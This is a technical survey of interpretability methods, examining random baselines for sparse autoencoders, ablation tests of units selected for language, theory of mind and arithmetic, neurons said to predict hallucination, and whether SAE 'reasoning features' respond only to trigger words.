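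Heap and colleagues measured how each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's share of the activity. A feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early to the late layers. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The interpretability score did not show this difference. But entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, because the control, whose features had no meaning, had consistently high entropy.

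Two other comparisons support the reply. First, the scores of trained and random networks do not always overlap. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that the scores separated trained from random transformers with a single layer. Second, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. A position in which a knight attacks two pieces at once does not correspond to any one token, so a random network cannot easily supply a feature for it.

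SAEs may also work on random networks because these networks preserve sparse structure already in their input. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z, which changes the features' directions but not their activities z. In simulations, Heap and colleagues found that small random networks made even unstructured noise easier to reconstruct from a few features, but they leave open how much each effect contributes in transformers.

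The results also depended on how the weights were randomised. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's initial weights did. A researcher who used only the initial weights might therefore attribute a difference to learning when it comes from the size of the weights.

A feature that is active only on the word "honest" could get an excellent interpretability score, and an SAE trained on a random network could contain a feature that scores equally well. To show that a feature represents honesty, a researcher would need evidence that it is also active on descriptions of honest conduct that do not use the word, and that the SAE on the random network has no such feature. Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average score, and they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned.

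### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which texts activate a feature are random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder are free to learn.
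- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They trained each on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared it with a normal SAE of the same size (73,728 features, about 160 active per token). They used automated interpretability and two other tests. Sparse probing selects the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as being in French, and measures how accurately that feature alone predicts the property. This is the contrast method with features as the units. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact while leaving others intact. For example, after an edit to the features for "Paris", the model should output Japan as the city's country but still output French as its language.

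In the headline comparisons, the frozen baselines scored close to the normal SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The following results are for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
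|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the normal SAE on causal editing. The 0.73 on causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which also had an interpretability score close to the normal SAE's but was significantly worse at probing with one feature. Across three layers in two language models, the normal SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, a gap that is not significant may still be real. The normal SAE's probing scores had a standard deviation of 0.026, almost as large as its lead of 0.03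 over the frozen decoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it appears. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary direction lying within the permitted distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The SAE therefore cannot align a feature fully with a concept, but it can align one partly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can set u to any of these directions, so a feature can have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.6 with a real concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline's good scores show that an SAE can do well on these tests without precise directions, but not that it can do so without learned directions.

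Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the free part to 0.31. This lowered the score for causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681 and the score for probing with one feature from 0.659 to 0.637, but much of the performance remained. The fully frozen decoder, which has no free part, scored only 0.554 on causal editing.

Outside layer 12 of Gemma, the causal editing test hardly distinguished one SAE from another. In Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, which is chance. Its causal editing score was still 0.485, against 0.527 for the normal SAE of the same design. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changes nothing would score about half. The close match between the editing scores of frozen and normal SAEs in that model is therefore uninformative.

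The frozen encoder gives the clearest evidence about whether features respond to the right texts, because its features activate according to random directions. About 30% of them had interpretability scores above 0.7, a large share for random directions, but the normal SAE averaged 0.90.

### A fully random autoencoder

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) used a stricter baseline. All the SAE's weights were replaced with random ones, and only a single activity threshold was set, so that about as many features were active per token as in the trained SAE. The trained SAE was a public one for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features and about 125 active per token. A second version of the baseline kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature had another feature's direction.

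Chanin ran six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. Three are like those above, although the probing test here uses five features, and a fourth repeats the probing on a broader set of tasks. The last two measure how removing features affects probes. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe for profession on data where profession and gender are correlated. It then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Targeted perturbation removes the features that most affect the probe for one profession and checks whether the probes for other professions still work.

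| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, broader set | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored below the trained one on all six measures. Five of the gaps are far larger than the variation between the three repetitions. The sixth, on targeted perturbation, is less certain because the trained SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029.

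The random SAE nonetheless scores high on sparse probing, achieving about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, if guessing gives 0.5. This is partly because its features are random directions through the activations of a trained language model, and those activations differ greatly between, for example, product reviews and news reports. Searching for the best features also raises the score. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it, roughly four times the typical value. Finding an honesty feature this way with an accuracy of 0.74 would not be evidence that the SAE had isolated honesty, unless a random SAE did worse on the same prompts.

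Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, because these tests use only the features' activity, not their directions. This helps explain why Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE with random directions but a trained encoder does well on the same tests. Their result is still not trivial, since the encoder learned to work with those random directions.

The two studies get similar results when they randomise the same part. With five features, the frozen encoder reached a probing accuracy of 0.731 against 0.849 for the normal SAE, a gap of 0.118, compared with 0.114 in Chanin's comparison. The gaps are this close partly by luck, since the SAE sizes and sets of tasks differed, but both studies suggest that a random encoder already does well and a learned one adds something. The results for causal editing differ more. A random SAE scored 0.291, while the SAEs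 with one frozen half scored 0.554 to 0.641. Training could adapt the other half of these SAEs to the random half, which seems to be enough for many edits.

### What each random baseline tests

| Study | Random part | Learned part | What a high baseline score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Language model | SAE | The test does not require a trained language model |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen decoder | Feature directions | Language model, encoder | The test does not require learned directions |
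| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Weights that decide when features are active | Language model, thresholds, decoder | The test does not require learned activity patterns |
| Chanin | Whole SAE | Language model | The language model's activations are enough, without a learned dictionary |

A claim that a model learned to represent honesty needs a comparison with a language model that has random weights, because only this baseline removes what the model learned. A claim that an SAE has isolated honesty in a single feature needs a comparison with a random SAE. If the random SAE does as well, honesty may still be easy to decode from the model, but the result is not evidence that the trained SAE isolated it. SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder help show which of the two a test depends on. In every case, the researcher has to repeat the search for the best feature on the random version.

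Random dictionaries can also serve as a baseline for reproducibility. If the features reflect something in the model, SAEs trained from different random starting points should learn many of the same ones. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of the directions in such SAEs with that of random dictionaries. With limited training compute, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value. For SAEs with more training, Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur between runs. An honesty feature that appears in one SAE may be absent from another, even when both score well.

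A test that separates trained from random SAEs can still be a poor measure of quality. Spurious correlation removal gave the random SAE a score of about zero, as it should. But when Chanin applied it to artificial data with known features, an SAE built with exactly the right features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of the usual ten, better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted perturbation with 500 features gave real SAEs lower scores as they trained longer.

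## Units selected for theory of mind, arithmetic and hallucination

Randomising a network's weights shows which results depend on training, but not what a particular unit does in the trained model. To learn that, researchers usually switch off the selected units and check whether task performance drops more than it does when they switch off an equal number of random units. Units selected for language pass this test by a wide margin, but units selected for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe or want) have mostly failed it. Comparing the selected units with units from a second, unrelated contrast is an even stricter test.

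### The language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. The localizer contrasts 240 sentences of twelve words with 240 strings of twelve invented words, such as "momp" and "detlerence". They recorded each unit (one coordinate of a layer's output) in every layer at the last token, ran a t-test on each, and kept the 1% that responded most selectively to sentences (1,310 units in Llama 3.1 8B).

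They located such units in 18 models. They set the units to zero in ten of these models and tested them on two grammar benchmarks and one benchmark of broader language understanding. For comparison, they also zeroed three random sets of the remaining units. The table gives averages over the ten models and three benchmarks.

| Units removed | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | |
| Random, 0.125% | 73.0 | −0.3 |
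| Language, 0.125% | 61.0 | −12.3 |
| Random, 1% | 70.9 | −2.4 |
| Language, 1% | 44.8 | −28.5 |

In every model, removing 1% of the units hurt performance by at least ten points more when they were language units than when they were chosen at random. Llama 3.1 8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of" when its language units were removed, but still finished the sentence correctly when random units were removed.

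These units clearly matter more than random ones, but this doesn't show that they matter only for language. A model that produces "of An O of" will also fail at arithmetic, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models could no longer do any task given in words. But people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason about other minds. The units responded more strongly to sentences than to equations or computer code, while random units had a different profile. This is better evidence for specialisation, but it concerns what the units respond to rather than what the model loses without them.

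### Theory of mind and arithmetic

The same paper reports tests of two more localizers. The theory-of-mind localizer uses the false-belief and outdated-photograph stories described earlier, ten of each. In one of the belief stories, a family leaves a game early and never learns the final score. The arithmetic localizer contrasts 100 sums that use numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 that use numbers up to 20. It is modelled on tests for the brain's multiple-demand network, which becomes more active as tasks get harder.

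AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the theory-of-mind units on ToMi, a set of short stories in which somebody moves an object. They tested the arithmetic units on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The results, averaged over ten models, look very different from those for language.

| Benchmark | No units removed | Selected 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, all questions | 64.9 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
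| ToMi, false beliefs only | 61.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 37.5 | 34.3 | 35.7 |

They nonetheless report specialised units for theory of mind in four models and for arithmetic in three. With ten models and only three random draws in each, a few such cases could arise by chance. In some models, removing random units did more damage than removing the selected ones. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 82% to 77% without its selected units and to 47% without random ones.

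In Phi-3.5, removing either set of units lowered the score on false beliefs from 51% to 18% but raised the score on true beliefs from 86% to at least 97%. A model would get such scores if it nearly always named the object's current location, so a change in answering habits can look like a loss of theory of mind.

Jamaa and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same two localizers, drew random units 15 times for each model, and tested on three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics, two of which include images. Removing the top 1% of units did not lower accuracy on any of the six benchmarks significantly more than removing the control units did.

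On MATH, ablating the bottom-ranked units did significantly more damage than ablating either the top-ranked or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues find this surprising because they regard the bottom units as the least active during the task. But they rank units by signed t-value, so the bottom 1% also distinguish hard from easy sums. They are the units whose responses are most reliably higher for the easy ones. Units with t-values near zero would have been a better example of uninvolved units. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with random units, which the top units also failed.

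Jamaa and colleagues then removed the arithmetic units and tested the models on theory of mind. This reduced performance on all three benchmarks more than removing the units selected for theory of mind did.

### A second contrast as the baseline

Random units are an easy baseline to beat because any contrast may select units that matter more than average. A unit with large, variable activity can respond strongly to many contrasts, and setting it to zero changes the model more than doing the same to a less active unit. Units from an unrelated contrast went through the same selection, so they are likely to share these properties. The following invented numbers show how much the choice of baseline can matter.

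| Units removed | Loss on theory of mind | Loss on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 points | 2 points |
| Selected for theory of mind | 10 points | 9 points |
| Selected for arithmetic | 9 points | 10 points |

Disabling the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on the theory-of-mind task by eight points more than disabling random units did. But disabling the arithmetic units lowered scores on that task by seven points more than random units, so only one point is specific to theory of mind. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which disabling each set of units harms its own task more than disabling the other set does. In Jamaa and colleagues' experiment, disabling the arithmetic units harmed performance on the theory-of-mind benchmarks more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did, so the theory-of-mind half of a double dissociation is missing.

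Contrasts between languages do better on this test. Wu and colleagues removed neurons selected for Chinese or for English, then measured how well each model predicted text in both languages. The sum of the two selective effects was significantly positive in all 17 models. The separate effects were less consistent and depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's predictions, the Chinese effect was significant in every model but the English one was not. When they ranked by activity alone, each effect was significant in seven of nine models. The two rankings can differ because a neuron can be very active for a language without contributing much to predicting it.

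Researchers can also improve the random baseline. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same number of random neurons as selected neurons in each layer, and changes their activity by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the random neurons did about 1% as much damage as changing the selected ones, and it affected the target language and other languages equally. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain why the selected neurons matter.

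The value assigned to the units can also matter. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment, setting units to the model's average activation instead of zero. This reduced accuracy by 7.88% for selected units and 5.82% for random units, a gap of about two points. In five of the seven models, the average activation was close to zero, so the two procedures were almost identical and the losses they caused correlated at 0.988 or more. The correlation was lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 (0.541), so the choice of value mattered there. A single average over all units is also an unnatural value for many of them, so using it is not clearly better than zeroing.

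### Whether ten stories were too few

Ten stories per condition are enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a person's brain but may be too few for a language model. As in the earlier calculation for paired prompts, the variance of t-values across units has two parts. With two separate groups of n prompts each, true effects with spread s contribute s²n/2, and sampling noise contributes about 1.

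If the spread is 0.2, as in the earlier example of past and present tense, true effects make up only a sixth of the variance in t-values with ten stories per side, two thirds with 100 prompts per side, and 83% with the language localizer's 240. The ten stories would then select units nearly at random, which would explain why removing those units did no more damage than removing random ones. It could also explain why removing the arithmetic units did more damage, since 100 sums per side would better identify generally responsive units. But if the spread were 1, roughly as it was for personality traits, true effects would make up 83% of the variance even with ten stories per side.

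A shortage of prompts explains the failure on MATH less convincingly, because the arithmetic localizer had 100 sums per side. The problem may be that the localizer covers only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes algebra, geometry and probability. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader stimuli for both localizers.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, test this more directly, with 1,400 stimuli and 20 models. They had GPT-5 write new stories modelled on material from brain-imaging studies and built several localizers from them. One localizer uses identical stories about an economic game and changes only the question, from what a player believes to how much money the player will have, which removes most differences in wording. With these stories, the difference in the selected units' responses also appeared in stories left out of the selection,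 in at least nine of ten splits of the data.

Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind, with an estimated regression effect of 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This was 0.06 more than the effect of removing the least responsive units (0.02 to 0.11). The difference is credible but small, since removing the least responsive units lowered performance about three quarters as much. The least responsive units are also probably an easier control to outperform than random units. Only the localizers based on false beliefs and on the economic game clearly outperformed this control, while the one based on moral responsibility did not.

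In further tests with some of the models, removing the same units also harmed entity tracking (following where things are in a text) about as much as it harmed theory of mind. A larger stimulus set therefore seems to help a little, but the units selected with it may support reading stories in general.

More data can also give weakly selective units a high t-value. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a model with units laid out on simulated brain tissue. The language units separated their two conditions by 1.39 standard deviations, while the theory-of-mind units separated theirs by only 0.15. The t-values were still similar, at 28.1 and 25.4, partly because the test counted each of about 600 units as an observation.

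### Selecting units by their effect on the answer

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report units that do pass a cross-task test, including units for social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or a story in which Ali wins a competition and one in which he loses.

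They selected neurons by attribution patching, which gives each neuron the score

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity shifts the model's preference for the correct answer. Suppose one neuron has an activity difference of 4 between the prompts and a gradient of 0.01, while another has a difference of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.2. Ranking by difference in activity would put the first neuron higher, although the second has five times the estimated effect on the answer.

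Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between tasks with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. They then disabled the neurons selected for one task while the model did another, replacing each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative prompt. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

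| Neurons selected for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero gave similar results, so the ablation method doesn't explain the difference from Jamaa and colleagues' findings. The use of gradients more likely explains it, though the models and tasks also differed. Ablating a domain's own neurons had the smallest effect for social reasoning. Two of the nine social reasoning tasks concern moral and social norms, but an average over the domain doesn't show whether these tasks share neurons with the tasks about beliefs.

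The tasks within a domain also resemble one another in wording. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, and three of the social tasks ask for emotions. Since the scores come from the last token before the answer, a neuron that makes "sad" more likely than "joyful" could rank highly in all three without contributing to any inference about Ali's state of mind. Han and colleagues checked for this kind of explanation and found that similarity of meaning between prompts did not fully explain the overlap between neurons. They also found that GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This supports their account, although GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides its ability to reason.

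### Neurons that predict hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict when a model will hallucinate. They collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model answered. They then trained a classifier with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

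In Gemma 3 4B, the classifier was right 76.9% of the time on trivia, compared with 62.0% for one using the same number of random neurons. Classifiers using the selected neurons did better than those using random ones in nearly all tests on six models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 43.1% with the selected neurons and 50.6% with random ones. When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, the models generally accepted false premises, gave in to a user's doubts and followed harmful instructions more often. They conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply.

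Cavus and colleagues re-tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and its medical counterpart, MedGemma 4B. Under their stricter definition, a question counts as hallucinated only if all ten sampled answers are wrong, and as faithful only if all ten are right. They also proposed a five-step protocol for testing such claims. The table gives the results for Gemma, and the intervention results from the fourth step appear further below.

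| Step | Grounds for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | Above 0.7 for more than 30% of neurons | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Selection repeated on resampled data | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Agreement with an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Intervention compared with random neurons from the same layers | No effect beyond random | See below |
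| Overlap between datasets | Near zero | 0 to 4 shared neurons |

The selected neurons detected hallucinations in both Gemma and MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a hallucinated answer scores higher than a faithful one, where 0.5 is chance. With four to nine neurons, Gemma reached 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions typed into a search engine. MedGemma scored somewhat lower on each.

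They state that these results exceed the original ones on the first two datasets, but the margins are calculated differently. Their margin of 0.311 on trivia is the distance from guessing on this measure, while the original margin of 0.149 is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also attribute the original margins to a different model family, although those margins exactly match Gao and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy averaged over the two classes is a closer comparison. The classifier trained on trivia averaged 71% on trivia, 78% on biomedical questions and 65% on search questions. Gao and colleagues' accuracies for the same model were 77%, 71% and 71%.

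### Arbitrary choices among correlated neurons

A high correlation with unselected neurons matters because of how the L1 penalty works. Training minimises the classifier's error plus a constant times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity. The prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights, so the classifier can divide a total weight of 1 between them in any way.

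| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of absolute weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so the choice between A and B is arbitrary. The L2 penalty favours equal weights.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but small differences can then decide which one the method keeps. In the simpler case of linear regression with two standardised neurons, let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the label and ρ the correlation between them. If c₁ is the larger, the second neuron gets a weight of zero whenever the penalty strength λ satisfies

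λ ≥ (c₂ − ρc₁)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.95, c₁ = 0.50 and c₂ = 0.48, the right-hand side is 0.1. Any penalty above 0.1 therefore removes the second neuron, although it predicts the label almost as well as the first. In another sample of questions, the second neuron's correlation with the label might be slightly higher than the first's, and the method would keep the second instead.

This fits the moderate stability that Cavus and colleagues found. For sets of equal size, Jaccard indices of 0.45 and 0.69 mean that two selections share 62% and 82% of their neurons, respectively. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share one. But the resampled datasets shared many questions, so selections from entirely new questions would probably agree less.

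Correlation can also explain the disagreement between the two penalties. If 20 neurons are nearly identical, L1 may put all the weight on one of them, which then ranks first. L2 splits the weight among all 20, so an unrelated neuron with a modest weight can rank above them. The low agreement is therefore a sign of redundancy, and doesn't mean that the neurons chosen by L1 carry no information about hallucination.

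Four of Gemma's neurons appeared in the selections for both trivia and biomedical questions, and one of these, in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's selection for biomedical questions. None appeared in all three of Gemma's selections. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the recurring neurons may represent larger groups of correlated neurons, so they would be useful for detecting hallucination but would not be its only location.

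### How far random neurons moved accuracy

Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off, doubled their activity, and intervened on random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Condition | Gemma, trivia | MedGemma, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Selected neurons off | 47.2% (−2.4) | 47.7% (−0.9) |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% (−0.6) | 46.7% (−1.9) |
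| Random neurons | 48.2% (−1.4) | 50.4% (+1.8) |

They conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect that random ones do not reproduce. The significance comes from McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. But they used it to compare the model with and without its selected neurons, not to compare the effects of selected and random neurons. In Gemma, removing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the reported effect. In MedGemma, it changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as removing the selected neurons, though in the opposite direction. To show that the selected neurons are special, a researcher would need to draw many random sets and count how often their effect is at least as large.

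The direction of the effect is also unexpected, because switching these neurons off should have raised accuracy if they caused false answers. Accuracy fell instead, possibly because the scoring counts refusals as errors, so a less compliant model could lose points by declining to guess. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models, which suggests that the interventions may have just disturbed the models a little.

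Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found no significant effect from switching off the selected neurons. In three models, this changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with roughly zero for random neurons. Neither study repeats Gao and colleagues' measurements of compliance, so the neurons could still influence compliance. A stricter control would intervene on unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this control but have not yet run it. If the correlated neurons had the same effect, the selected neurons would have no special role.

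Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether detection carries over between six domains, including moral judgement, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is again guessing, classifiers averaged 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in others. On moral judgement, a classifier trained on that domain scored 0.846 and one trained on trivia scored 0.634. In one model, a classifier trained to predict errors about code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it was wrong far more often than right.

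Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that different neurons produce hallucinations in different domains. But several of their domains are classification tasks, where a "hallucination" is just a wrong choice. If a model condemns too many actions, most of its errors will be about acceptable actions. A classifier could then predict the errors by recognising acceptable actions, without detecting anything about hallucination. It would be useless in other domains, and could do worse than guessing where errors follow the opposite pattern. Classifiers did transfer between Cavus and colleagues' three sets of open-ended questions, where such a bias is less likely, with scores of 0.626 to 0.868.

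## Reasoning features and the words that trigger them

Units can matter more than random ones and still respond only to particular words. Models that write out their reasoning before answering use phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" far more often than ordinary text does. A contrast between the two kinds of text can therefore select features that respond to reasoning, to these phrases or to both. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this confound. In most configurations, a majority of the features responded to a few inserted words, and none that went through the full test met the criteria for a reasoning feature. This is good evidence against the usual way of finding such features, but weaker evidence that models lack them.

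### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues studied six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They took reasoning texts from two collections of step-by-step solutions, one to hard mathematics problems and one to general questions. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and academic writing. They used 1,000 texts from each source and cut each one to 64 tokens, or about fifty words.

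For each feature, they recorded the highest activation in every passage and calculated the effect size d between reasoning and other text. They then kept the 100 features with the largest d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04.

The two sets of text differ in more than reasoning. For example, language models wrote the mathematics solutions, often in the first person, while people wrote most of the Pile. The paper doesn't test an arbitrary contrast, such as model-written recipes against the Pile, so it doesn't show how many features would reach these effect sizes in a contrast unrelated to reasoning.

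The selection also favours features that respond to common phrases. Suppose a feature has the same activation on a share p of the reasoning passages and is inactive on every other passage. Its d is √(2p/(1 − p)), which is 1.41 if p is 50% but only 0.14 if p is 1%. Candidates also had to score higher on a random reasoning passage than on a random Pile passage at least 60% of the time. If ties count as half, this feature would have to be active on at least 20% of the reasoning passages. A feature for the phrase "I need to" might easily qualify, but a feature for one specific step, such as noticing a contradiction, would probably be active on too few passages.

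### Inserting the trigger words

Ma and colleagues next found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile, using eight methods. Four methods inserted three tokens, either at the start, at scattered positions, in place of random words, or as a comma-separated list. Two inserted short sequences, either two pairs of tokens or one triple. The other two inserted tokens together with words that often precede them.

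The experiment compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by the largest d that any of the eight methods produced. The table shows the number of features in each class for four configurations. The first three classes also require a significant difference.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Token-driven (d ≥ 0.8) | Partially (0.5 to 0.8) | Weakly (0.2 to 0.5) | Context-dependent |
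|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

In their summary, Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidate features respond to the tokens alone across 22 configurations. That range covers only the 14 main configurations and includes weak effects. In those 14, only 23% to 66% of candidates were strictly token-driven. The other eight configurations add three models and two other ways of ranking features. Across all 22, the ranges are 43% to 96% for any effect and 1% to 66% for strictly token-driven features.

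Sampling noise can't explain much of this. With 500 passages on each side, a d of 0.2 corresponds to a test statistic of about 3.2, and chance would rarely produce a value that large even in the best of eight attempts. But the baseline is unmodified text, so the test doesn't separate the effect of these particular words from the effect of inserting any words. In one configuration, placing the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of features. Three unrelated words at the start might also have raised some activations, and a control with other words from the reasoning texts would show by how much.

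In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate this mean. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap in the median.

The classification seems reproducible. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, reran the procedure on the DeepSeek model and found 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, almost the same counts as in the table.

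Lin and colleagues also measured how much context each feature depends on. They calculated how strongly a small change to each preceding token would affect the feature's activation, then took the entropy of these influences, which is higher when the influence is spread evenly over more tokens. In the DeepSeek model's layer 19, context-dependent features averaged 4.68 bits and token-driven ones 4.38, equivalent to equal influence from about 26 and 21 tokens. A feature for the name "Robert" in a smaller model had 0.98 bits, equivalent to about two tokens. Many token-driven features therefore probably do more than detect single words, although a feature can depend on a long context without representing reasoning.

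### Searching for counterexamples

From each configuration, up to 20 features classified as context-dependent went on to another test. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, received a feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages that activated it, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that fit the pattern but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

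A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B, for example, was active on solutions to simple word problems when the solutions began with "First, I need to". It was just as active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but did not respond to a reworded solution that started from seven marbles and added two more.

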